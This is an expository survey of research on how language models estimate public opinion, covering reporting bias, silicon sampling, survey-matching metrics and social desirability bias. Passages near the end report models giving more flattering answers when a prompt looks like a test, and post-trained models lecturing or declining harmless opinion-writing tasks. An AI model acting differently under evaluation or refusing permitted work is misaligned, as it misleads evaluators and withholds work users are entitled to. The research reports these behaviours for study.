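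People write this way because they expect readers to know the obvious already, but they often reveal what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Gordon and Van Durme suggest collecting such sentences to learn what usually goes unstated.

Sentences about opinions can contain similar hints. A writer who begins "I know this is unpopular, but" implies that most people disagree, though this is a second-order belief and may be wrong.

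Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, used colours to test whether language models inherit reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", because writers have more reason to mention a colour when it is unusual. The researchers asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with word counts and with the predictions of small language models such as GPT-2.

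The models' predictions correlated with the word counts at about 0.63 but with people's judgments at only 0.40 to 0.43. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, GPT-2 chose the right colour 40% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the colour that most often preceded the object's name in books. Models that had also learned from images did better, as one would expect if the missing information was outside the text.

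Much larger models did far better from text alone. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* with models of up to 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The table shows their results for objects with one typical colour, after each model had seen five worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | Correct colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with word counts |
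|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 billion | 20% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 54% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 81% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

As the models grew, their predictions moved closer to people's judgments, while their correlation with word counts levelled off or fell. This is what the second hypothesis predicts. A model that only reproduced the frequency of short phrases would not have improved in this way.

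Liu and colleagues counted only two- and three-word phrases, so they note that the larger models may have remembered longer passages that state the usual colour, rather than inferred it. They also counted phrases in Google's book collection, not in the text that the models had learned from. The larger models' success depended partly on the worked examples. Without them, the largest PaLM was right only 53% of the time, so it seems to have had information about colours that it did not use when given the question alone.

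Colours may also be easier for models than matters of degree. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found that five models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. When both events were possible, the models less consistently favoured the likelier one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy rather than the boy tutoring his nanny. Support for a policy is also a matter of degree, and a model estimating it has to distinguish 40% from 60%. The models tested were fairly small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

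### Learning which sources to believe

A model would have to give more weight to some kinds of text than others to infer private opinion from public text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to do this in training. They gave famous people invented names and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random strings, which labelled its source. The training data also included questions and answers about the invented names. The answers always agreed with one source's statements and contradicted the other's.

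In a second round, the researchers trained the model on new statements from both sources, with no questions or answers to check them against. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the names that the reliable source had introduced. Nothing in the second round rewarded this difference, so it must have come from what the model learned in the first.

The effect was small, but it grew with model size. On a more direct test, the model did better with statements from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

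*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment, in which two news sources gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. Other training examples matched one source more often than the other. The model learned to give the more reliable source's answer in every condition. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as inference, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the model's other training data.

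Models can also combine hints scattered across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then state that the city was Paris, though no document had named it. Such inferences were unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

Models also pick up information about who is writing. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a search for signs of party affiliation in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using labelled text from the US Congress. Given one random text from each party, a single measurement of that activity could identify the Republican one about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this signal as the model wrote changed its output. Recognising Republican writing is a first step towards adjusting for how much Republicans write, but it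 provides no information about Republicans who write nothing.

In the experiments on reliability, the training data always contained something to check the sources against. Elections provide such a check, because a corpus may contain posts and polls from before a vote as well as the result. But most questions never go to a secret ballot. A model might learn from elections that some kinds of writing are poor evidence of how people vote, and then apply this to those other questions. None of these experiments tested whether models can generalize that far.

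People who pretend under social pressure tend to pretend in the same direction, which may make the error harder to remove. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%.

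The contrast was not perfect, since the correct rule did slightly better than a different false rule that changed only the first step of the calculation. Opinions also have no equivalent of a correct solution, so this is only an analogy. Still, the approved opinion in a repressive country resembles the consistent rule more than random mistakes. Repetition by many writers would not by itself lead a model to discount it.

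### Why opinions are harder than colours

Writers have no reason to hide the colour of a banana, and they mention it when it is relevant, for instance in a recipe or a children's book. But a person who conceals an opinion tries not to let it slip, and the reasons people give for a feigned opinion can add misleading hints about what they believe.

The distortion in writing about colours also has a fairly constant direction, since unusual colours are mentioned disproportionately often. A model could learn this from objects whose usual colour the text states, and apply it to the rest. Social pressure varies in direction, so a correction learned from American posts about race would probably be useless for Russian posts about the war.

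Candid accounts are hard to weigh as well. People on both sides of an argument claim that a silent majority agrees with them, but at most one side can be right. Researchers could check the colours by asking crowdworkers, who had no reason to lie, but private opinion can't be checked so simply.

Opinions are easier to learn than colours in one way, because pollsters publish numbers that a model can memorise. But news reports of direct polls probably far outnumber discussions of list experiments, so a model that followed the balance of text about polls would repeat the opinions people give when asked directly.

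## How closely models match survey distributions

Researchers also test models against published polls. In most of these tests, a model scores well if it reproduces the percentages that a pollster reported. A perfect score would therefore mean that the model had matched what people tell pollsters, including anything they misreport.

### Three ways to get percentages from a model

Suppose a survey asks how much people trust the courts, with the options "a lot", "some" and "not at all". To get a model's version of the results, a researcher can label the options A, B and C and look up the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next word. If those probabilities are 35%, 10% and 5%, with the other half going to unrelated text, she rescales them to 70%, 20% and 10%. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used these answer probabilities,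 and many later studies copied its method. The method takes little compute, but companies often reveal probabilities for only the few most likely next words, or for none.

A researcher can use silicon sampling, which means asking the model to answer a survey question as each of 1,000 invented people. If 700 choose "a lot", 200 "some" and 100 "not at all", the resulting distribution is 70%, 20% and 10%. She can also ask the model what percentage of adults would choose each option, and it might write "70, 20, 10".

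The three methods often give different results. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin. Their prompt gave the coin's probability of heads and asked for a flip, but the models' next-word probabilities for heads and tails were often far from correct. The models' stated percentages were much closer, and so was the share of heads when they wrote out 30 flips. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines the same kind of disagreement for opinions, where the answer with the highest next-word probability may not be the one with the highest stated percentage.

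### Measuring the error

Suppose the survey found 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model gave 70%, 20% and 10%. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ · Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = ½ · (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20.

pₖ is the share of survey respondents who chose option *k*, and qₖ is the share of the model's answers that chose it. A value of 0.20 means a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the survey.

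Total variation ignores how far an answer has to move. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question to which everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" would both have a total variation of 1, although "a fair amount" is much closer to the truth. For ordered scales they therefore used Wasserstein distance, which compares running totals. In the courts example, the running totals after the first and second options are 50% and 80% in the survey, and 70% and 90% for the model:

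W = |0.50 − 0.70| + |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.30.

The model's answers would have to move an average of 0.30 steps along the scale. If the model had given 70%, 30% and 0%, total variation would still be 0.20, but Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.40.

For comparison, a uniform guess that gives each option a third would have a total variation distance of 0.17 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.30 here. The model did worse than this guess by total variation, although it correctly identified the most popular answer.

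Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, convert errors into numbers of people. A model is worth *r* respondents if its squared error is as large, on average, as that of a poll of *r* randomly chosen people:

r = average of Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ average of Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

For the courts example, this is 0.62 ÷ 0.06, or about 10 people. Bang and colleagues average over hundreds of questions because a model could do well on any one of them by chance.

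### Early results

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) popularized silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real people from the American National Election Studies and had it answer as each of them. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between the simulated and real answers. Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced random silicon sampling, in which researchers invent people by sampling at random from a group's overall make-up instead of using real profiles. The results depend on which demographic characteristics the prompt mentions.

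Santurkar and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked nine models 1,498 questions from Pew surveys without telling them whom to imitate. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. One heavily post-trained model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The models were giving their own answers, not estimating what Americans think, but asking them to answer as members of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

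Even when simulated totals look right, the relationships between variables may be wrong. For example, a researcher might use a regression to estimate how much support for a policy rises with age or income. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that 48% of such estimates from simulated answers differed substantially from those based on the real election study.

### Stating percentages and imitating people

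Models are generally better at describing a population than at imitating its members. Meister and colleagues asked models for the opinions of groups, such as Democrats or women, on politics, global issues and books. The table shows the average total variation for each method. A uniform guess scored 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 written answers | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
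| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Part of the gap between stated percentages and written answers may come from the small sample of answers. Even 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution would differ from it by a total variation of 0.115. But sample size cannot explain why the answer probabilities of all three models were worse than a uniform guess.

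Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini and 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they asked the model both to answer 20 times as a member of the group and to state the group's percentages once. The stated percentages were closer to the survey results than the 20 simulated answers were in 77% of cases.

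Newer models have not closed this gap. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and on personality questions answered on a five-point scale. When Claude Opus 5 imitated individuals on the personality questions, given their demographic details, its Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.73 steps, compared with 0.36 when it stated percentages. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 0.88 and 0.39. Resampling the human answers gives a distance of 0.26, so the stated percentages were not far from the best possible score. The contrast is similar to the one for opinion polls, although these are personality questions.

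Post-training probably explains part of the difference. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after post-training, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. Post-training made the models worse at imitating people but generally better at stating percentages. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, it raised the total variation of imitated answers from 0.27 to 0.43 and lowered that of stated percentages from 0.22 to 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated percentages, scored 0.14. A uniform guess scored 0.27, so by this measure OLMo's imitation was no better than guessing even before post-training, though its Wasserstein distance was clearly lower.

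These results are consistent with a model repeating the balance of opinion in its training text in one kind of output but not another. They do not show how the model estimates public opinion. It might combine many kinds of evidence or draw on a memorised poll.

### Simulated people who are too alike

Simulated respondents usually vary less than real ones. This can happen even when a model makes the best possible prediction for each person. Suppose 70% of a group agree with a statement and nothing in the prompt distinguishes those who agree from those who don't. Predicting "agree" for everyone is right 70% of the time, but the simulated group is unanimous. If the model instead answers "agree" at random 70% of the time, the simulated group matches the real split, but only 58% of the individual predictions are right. Improving accuracy for individuals can therefore reduce accuracy for the group,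 and vice versa.

In BehaviorBench, the best general-purpose models' answers had 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human answers. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93% but was much worse at predicting individuals. Gong and colleagues found that the answers of simulated individuals varied far too little, while the percentages models stated implied slightly too much variation. The error in the standard deviation was ten times as large for the simulated individuals.

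In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three language models to predict whether each of 340 people in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, agreed that vaccines are safe. They gave the models six facts about each person, including party, age and education. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same facts and tested it on people it had not been fitted to.

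| Source | Main result | Wasserstein distance | Variance relative to real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70% agreed, 26% neutral, 4% disagreed | 0 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model | – | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% in a single category | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% disagreed | 0.56 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | everyone agreed | 0.67 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini almost never chose the neutral answer, which a quarter of respondents gave. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude were wrong in opposite directions. Claude's answers varied too much because it predicted far more opposition to vaccines than the survey found, and its errors were largest for Republicans. Gemini's variance was close to the survey's, but its distribution was still further from the survey than the statistical model's.

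Models may also exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that when post-trained models imitated groups such as Democrats and Republicans, the differences between groups were about twice as large as in reality. Before post-training, the same models showed only about 70% of the real differences. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) likewise describes simulated publics as more polarised than real ones but less varied within each party. A model that gave every simulated Republican the typical Republican answer would make both errors.

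### Predicting individual answers in Taiwan

Most tests give a model only demographic facts about each person. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) added survey answers, taken from a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. For each person, they gave three open models five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 others.

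The best model, Qwen3.5, was exactly right 52% of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method, was right 58% of the time after being trained on data from about 960 other people in the same survey. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 47% of the time. The prompts gave the share of the population that chose each answer, so a model could have reached 47% from those shares alone. The person's other 28 answers and Qwen3.5's general knowledge of politics added only about five points.

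Average accuracy ranged from 67% on which party would best improve welfare to 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The researchers interpret this as evidence that attitudes closely tied to party are easier to predict. But the three topics with the lowest accuracy also all used a scale from 0 to 10, where an exact match is much harder. The scale doesn't fully explain the low accuracy on the independence question, because the random forest was right 56% of the time on the same scale.

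Ku and colleagues examined whether safety training had made the models cautious about this sensitive subject. Removing the models' tendency to refuse raised accuracy on sovereignty from 12% to 19% for Gemma 3 but lowered it from 28% to 19% for gpt-oss, so caution cannot fully explain the models' errors.

The random forest's predictions also varied less than the real answers. Their standard deviation averaged 72% of the real figure, compared with 67% to 85% for the language models. A narrow spread of simulated answers therefore does not by itself show that a model learned from one-sided text, since methods that never use such text also produce it. The language models may have done relatively well here because their prompts contained the population percentages.

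### Option order, wording and researchers' choices

Some models respond more to the layout of a question than to its content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked 43 models 25 census questions about facts such as sex, income and health insurance, and recorded the probability of each answer. All the models had a substantial bias linked to the label "A", and many smaller ones chose it most of the time. Reversing the order of the options could turn a mostly male simulated population into a mostly female one.

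The researchers then averaged the results over different orders to remove this bias. For models without post-training, the averaged answers were close to uniformly distributed whatever the question. Real answers vary much more from question to question. For example, about half of Americans are female, but very few have given birth in the past year. Post-training made answers less uniform, but it tended to bring them closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

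A model that spreads probability almost evenly across the answer options will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55 to 45 on an issue and another splits 80 to 20, a model that splits 50 to 50 is closer to the first, even if its training data contained no writing by that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this could account for many apparent similarities between models and demographic groups, including in surveys that earlier researchers had used. Finding the group that a model's answer probabilities match best is therefore not enough to show whose views a corpus over-represents.

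Larger and newer models are less prone to such mechanical errors, but the wording of the prompt still matters. Huang and Lee moved party affiliation to the start of each person's profile and rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record. On a question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, these changes improved agreement with individual answers for two of the three models, and perhaps slightly for the third. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal style made the overall distribution less accurate on average. A researcher who tuned the prompt on individual answers could therefore make the population estimate worse without noticing.

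Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested the combined effect of such choices. He took 85 people who had completed questionnaires on racial preferences and on whether people get what they deserve, and simulated their answers in 252 ways. The versions differed in the model, its settings, how much information it was given about each person, and whether it answered the questions together or separately. He checked whether each version ranked people correctly and reproduced both the spread of answers and the correlation between the two questionnaires. Versions that did well on one test often did poorly on another, and none was best on all three.

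With only 85 people and two questionnaires, the study cannot show how widely this holds. Still, a researcher with no real answers to check against has no good way to choose among 252 defensible results and could report the one she expected.

### How current models perform

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) was the first large standard test of how closely models match human answers. It combined 20 sets of human answers and scored models on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first of 45 models with 40.8, and ten did worse than a uniform guess. Larger models did better, but letting models reason for longer did not help. Post-training improved results on questions where most people agreed but harmed them on questions that divided people, which are often the ones pollsters care about most.

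In late 2026, Bang and colleagues tested 16 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes around the world. Most of the models stated percentages directly, without searching the web. The table compares their estimates with ones that need no language model.

| Source of estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 |
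| Five smaller open models | 6 to 8 |
| Average answer to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Another population's answer to the same question | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |
| All 16 models combined | 25 |

If a population is split 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is better than guessing, but a poll of 1,000 would have a typical error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy also varies widely across questions and surveys. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, which cover many populations that write less online, even the best model was only as accurate as a poll of 13 to 17 people.

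Combining models barely helped because they made similar mistakes. When Claude Fable 5.2 was off by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between leading models is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on much the same public record and lack the same information. A slant in public text that affected all the models would produce shared errors like these, but so would a lack of data on the same topics.

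Models are much more accurate when the prompt contains real results. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for groups such as women or Republicans were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group, or 163 when the researchers gave it the national result. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Imam, whose company sells such simulations, gave national results to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and asked them to estimate the answers of groups within each country. Their total variation was about 0.06, far lower than in the other studies. But a simple statistical model given the same national results scored 0.07, so most of the accuracy came from the figures in the prompt.

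### Remembered results

A model can match a survey because its training data contained the results. Gong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, since their survey appeared seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. They thought it unlikely that the data included results for each demographic group, but they could not check.

The best sign of memorisation comes from the General Social Survey. Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 respondents on 21 of the survey's questions, compared with 13 to 79 respondents on the other six survey programmes. Researchers have published and discussed the General Social Survey's results for decades, so Bang and colleagues suspect the model had seen them. Easier questions could also explain some of the difference.

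To rule out direct recall, Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after all the models had been trained. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions, more than on the older surveys. This increase isn't evidence that models are better at predicting new results, because the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. But the test shows that much of the models' accuracy does not depend on having seen the exact results.

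Testing a model on new polls rules out only memorisation of those particular results, and recall of older polls could still help. Pollsters repeat questions, and opinions often change slowly. For 44 questions that one American poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone predicted the later one as accurately as a sample of 286 respondents would. A model that had memorised a comparable poll from the previous year could do well on a new one without inferring anything about public opinion from other text.

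### What a match proves

A close match shows that a model can reproduce survey answers, not that those answers reflect what people privately think. A benchmark built from direct surveys can therefore penalise a model for getting closer to private opinion. In Russia, 71% of respondents said they supported the war in Ukraine when asked directly, while a list experiment put support at 61%. Measured against the direct survey, a model that gave 71% would have a total variation distance of 0, while one that gave 61% would have a distance of 0.10 and rank lower.

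Current models are also too inaccurate for a single question to show whether they follow survey or private opinion. Where support is 71%, a model as accurate as a sample of 49 respondents has a typical error of 6 or 7 points, and one as accurate as a sample of 15 has an error of about 12. The gap between survey and private opinion is often smaller than these errors, so an answer of 66% could be a poor estimate of either.

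Models that predict survey results more accurately would not necessarily be closer to private opinion. Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the results of other questions to test whether this improved its estimates. Results from questions that other pollsters asked in the same week raised the estimates' worth only from 30 to 31 respondents, while results from the same survey raised it to 54. Much of this benefit comes from related questions, since views of one politician help to predict views of another. But the researchers note that questions in the same survey also share its sample and any errors from its methods. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching that pollster's errors more closely.

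*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) warns that a model may reproduce patterns in survey answers without representing the attitudes behind them. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that matching survey answers also doesn't show that a model can predict behaviour, because people often don't do what they tell researchers they intend to do.

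## Models' bias toward socially approved answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that others would approve of. Language models' errors on sensitive questions can lean toward the approved answer, even though models have no reputations to protect. This bias could come from the pretraining corpus, since people write public text with an audience in mind, or from post-training, since developers reward answers that raters consider appropriate.

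### Giving an error a direction

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared the answers of three post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, with those of survey respondents. It used ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on subjects such as refugees, gun regulation and same-sex marriage. Each model answered as 5,441 invented people, the same number as in the survey data. Each person had eight characteristics, including party, age and race, drawn at random from the survey's totals.

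The researchers first measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ · Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ · Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ).

As before, pₖ and qₖ are the survey's and the model's shares for option *k*, and mₖ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Divergence measures the size of an error but not its direction. Suppose people split evenly between an approved answer and a disapproved one. A model that gives the approved answer 80% of the time and a model that gives it 20% of the time both have a divergence of 0.07. Chapala and colleagues therefore added a signed desirability gap:

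D = (S_model − S_people) / Z.

For most questions, S is the share who chose the approved answer and Z is 1. For ordered scales, S is the average position, with higher values closer to the approved end, and Z is the length of the scale. In the example, the gap is +0.30 for the first model and −0.30 for the second.

Five annotators, three of them the researchers themselves, decided which answer Americans would generally approve of. They found one for nine of the ten questions, all but the one about the state of the economy. All five agreed from the start on seven questions and settled the rest by discussion. They did not check their labels with a sample of the American public. The table gives averages over the nine questions, and its last column uses the absolute value of each gap.

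| Model | Divergence | Signed gap | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | +0.224 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.141 | +0.117 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.078 | +0.187 | 0.198 |

All three models gave the approved answer more often than survey respondents did, but not on every question. Llama 8B's gap was +0.42 on admitting refugees and −0.33 on gun regulation. Llama 70B tended to choose answers at both extremes, so some of its errors cancelled out in the signed average. If respondents overstated approved views, the models would be further from private opinion than from the survey answers.

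### Approved, left-leaning or merely popular

On all nine questions, the approved answer was also the more left-leaning one. On income inequality, for example, liberal respondents scored 0.78 and conservatives scored 0.18, where 1 would mean that everyone chose the approved answer. A model that leaned left for any reason would therefore have a positive gap, even if social approval did not influence its answers. One such reason is that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in training data, as Ceron and colleagues found.

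Two questions help distinguish a bias toward approved answers from a liberal bias, because liberals and conservatives answered them similarly. On drug addiction, liberals scored 0.79 and conservatives 0.62. Llama 8B and GPT-4.1-mini both scored 0.30 above the overall human score of about 0.70, so nearly every simulated respondent must have given the approved answer. A left-leaning model that answered like a typical group of liberals would have scored only about 0.79.

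A model can produce a positive gap just by exaggerating the most popular answer. If 70% of people choose an answer and the model gives it every time, the gap is +0.30 whether or not anyone approves of the answer. The other question, on gender roles, helps separate popularity from approval because only about 5% of people gave the approved answer. GPT-4.1-mini almost never gave it, so its results on both questions look more like exaggerated majorities than a pull toward approval. Llama 8B gave it about 30% of the time. Popularity can't explain that, but random guessing among three answers would produce a similar figure. The study therefore shows that these models' errors have a direction, but it can't show that social approval is the cause.

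### Changing the question

Chapala and colleagues also tested whether different prompts would shrink the gaps. They counted a change as reducing social desirability bias only if a question started with a positive gap and both the gap and the divergence fell. If they hadn't required the divergence to fall, they would have counted a new version of the income inequality question that narrowed GPT-4.1-mini's gap by 0.04 but raised its divergence by 0.05.

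The table shows how much each change in the prompt altered the average size of the gap. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero when each question counts as one observation.

| Change | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person phrasing alone | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Third-person phrasing, plus other edits to four questions | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
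| Reversed questions (six only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to value logic and evidence | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Request for sincerity and promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Third-person phrasing, which asks what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, helped most reliably. It removed about a fifth of the average gap for Llama 8B and GPT-4.1-mini and clearly reduced Llama 8B's divergence, but it did not help Llama 70B. Most of the other average effects did not generalise beyond the questions tested, because with so few questions one or two unusual results can determine the average.

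Survey researchers often promise not to judge people so that they will answer more candidly, but this promise widened the gap for GPT-4.1-mini. The promise may have made the prompt look more like an evaluation, though the study did not test this. Reversing a question sometimes changed its subject. For example, a question about a man working while a woman stays at home became one about a couple sharing both roles, and all three models did much worse on the reversed version.

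Third-person phrasing might work because the prompt seems less like a test of the model, or because the model is less likely to agree with the user's presumed opinion. It might also lead the model to predict people's answers instead of imitating a respondent, which would fit the evidence that models describe populations better than they imitate their members. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

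The results were more consistent over time than across countries. With the full rewording, GPT-4.1-mini's bias fell on the same four of eight questions in the 2020 and 2024 American surveys. In a different survey covering the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, the bias fell in all three countries on only two of eight questions.

### When a model seems to be under evaluation

The idea that models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test comes partly from experiments in late 2023. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions, with a new conversation for each batch. The more questions GPT-4 received at once, the more outgoing, conscientious and emotionally stable its answers became. With 20 questions per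 batch, its scores were on average 1.20 human standard deviations closer to the desirable end than with one, equivalent to a person moving from the middle of the population to above 88% of it.

Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a personality test shifted its answer to a single question about as much as showing it five questions at once, so the number of questions can't be the whole explanation. Reversing the wording of every item cut the shift by more than half, which means a habit of agreeing with statements may account for some of it. Recognising the test doesn't fully determine the size of the shift either. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all identified the questionnaire from five items more than 90% of the time, but with batches of ten, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations and Claude 3 Opus by 0.62.

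These shifts are differences between a model's own answers, not between its answers and any kind of public opinion. They could come from post-training or from a training corpus in which people who discuss their personality test results tend to present themselves well.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) assigned invented personalities to nine models and gave them the same questionnaire under instructions either to answer honestly or to make a good impression. The two sets of answers differed greatly on ordinary rating scales. They differed much less when models had to choose between pairs of about equally desirable statements, and these answers still largely matched the assigned personalities. Because the models were told to make a good impression, the experiment measures how easy a questionnaire is to distort, not how much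 models distort their answers unprompted.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

A base model is one that has completed pretraining but not post-training. If researchers put the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version, they can split the total gap into two parts:

D_post = D_base + (D_post − D_base).

Suppose 60% of survey respondents give the approved answer, while the base model gives it 66% of the time and the post-trained version 85%. The gap between the post-trained model and the respondents is 25 points, of which 6 were present before post-training and 19 appeared during it. The 6 points are only a rough measure of the corpus's slant, because base models often misunderstand questions or guess. Recent corpora also contain text written by post-trained chatbots, so a base model may have learned some of their habits. Chapala and colleagues tested no base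 models, so the gaps they found can't be divided this way.

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Each prompt described someone by a characteristic such as religion or party, stated that this person liked, disliked or was neutral toward a group, and left the model to write the person's opinion of that group. A third of the prompts stated a dislike. Base models wrote something negative in about a third of their answers, while post-trained models did so in about 9%, even when instructed not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant.

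Without that instruction, the post-trained models lectured about morality in about 40% of answers, compared with about 1% for base models. They were also much less willing than base models to give opinions about groups that are not sensitive, such as people whose favourite colour was orange, green or purple. The two kinds of model did not differ in how negative they were about cargo shorts. The post-trained models seem to have learned to avoid disparaging people, whether or not the particular view was taboo.

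Lyman and colleagues compared models' answers with survey responses from 1,322 Americans, who had each written four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. They gave the models these people's characteristics and the same task. Base models' descriptions were more negative than the respondents', while post-trained models' were more positive. Both the respondents and the base models used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced this difference in the models.

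In this task, post-training moved answers from more negative than the survey results to more polite than them. The base models' excess negativity might reflect a corpus dominated by people with strong political feelings, though the experiment did not examine the corpus. Post-training did bring the models closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, and post-trained models followed instructions better. Lyman and colleagues had to drop one pair of models because neither version could reliably produce four words.

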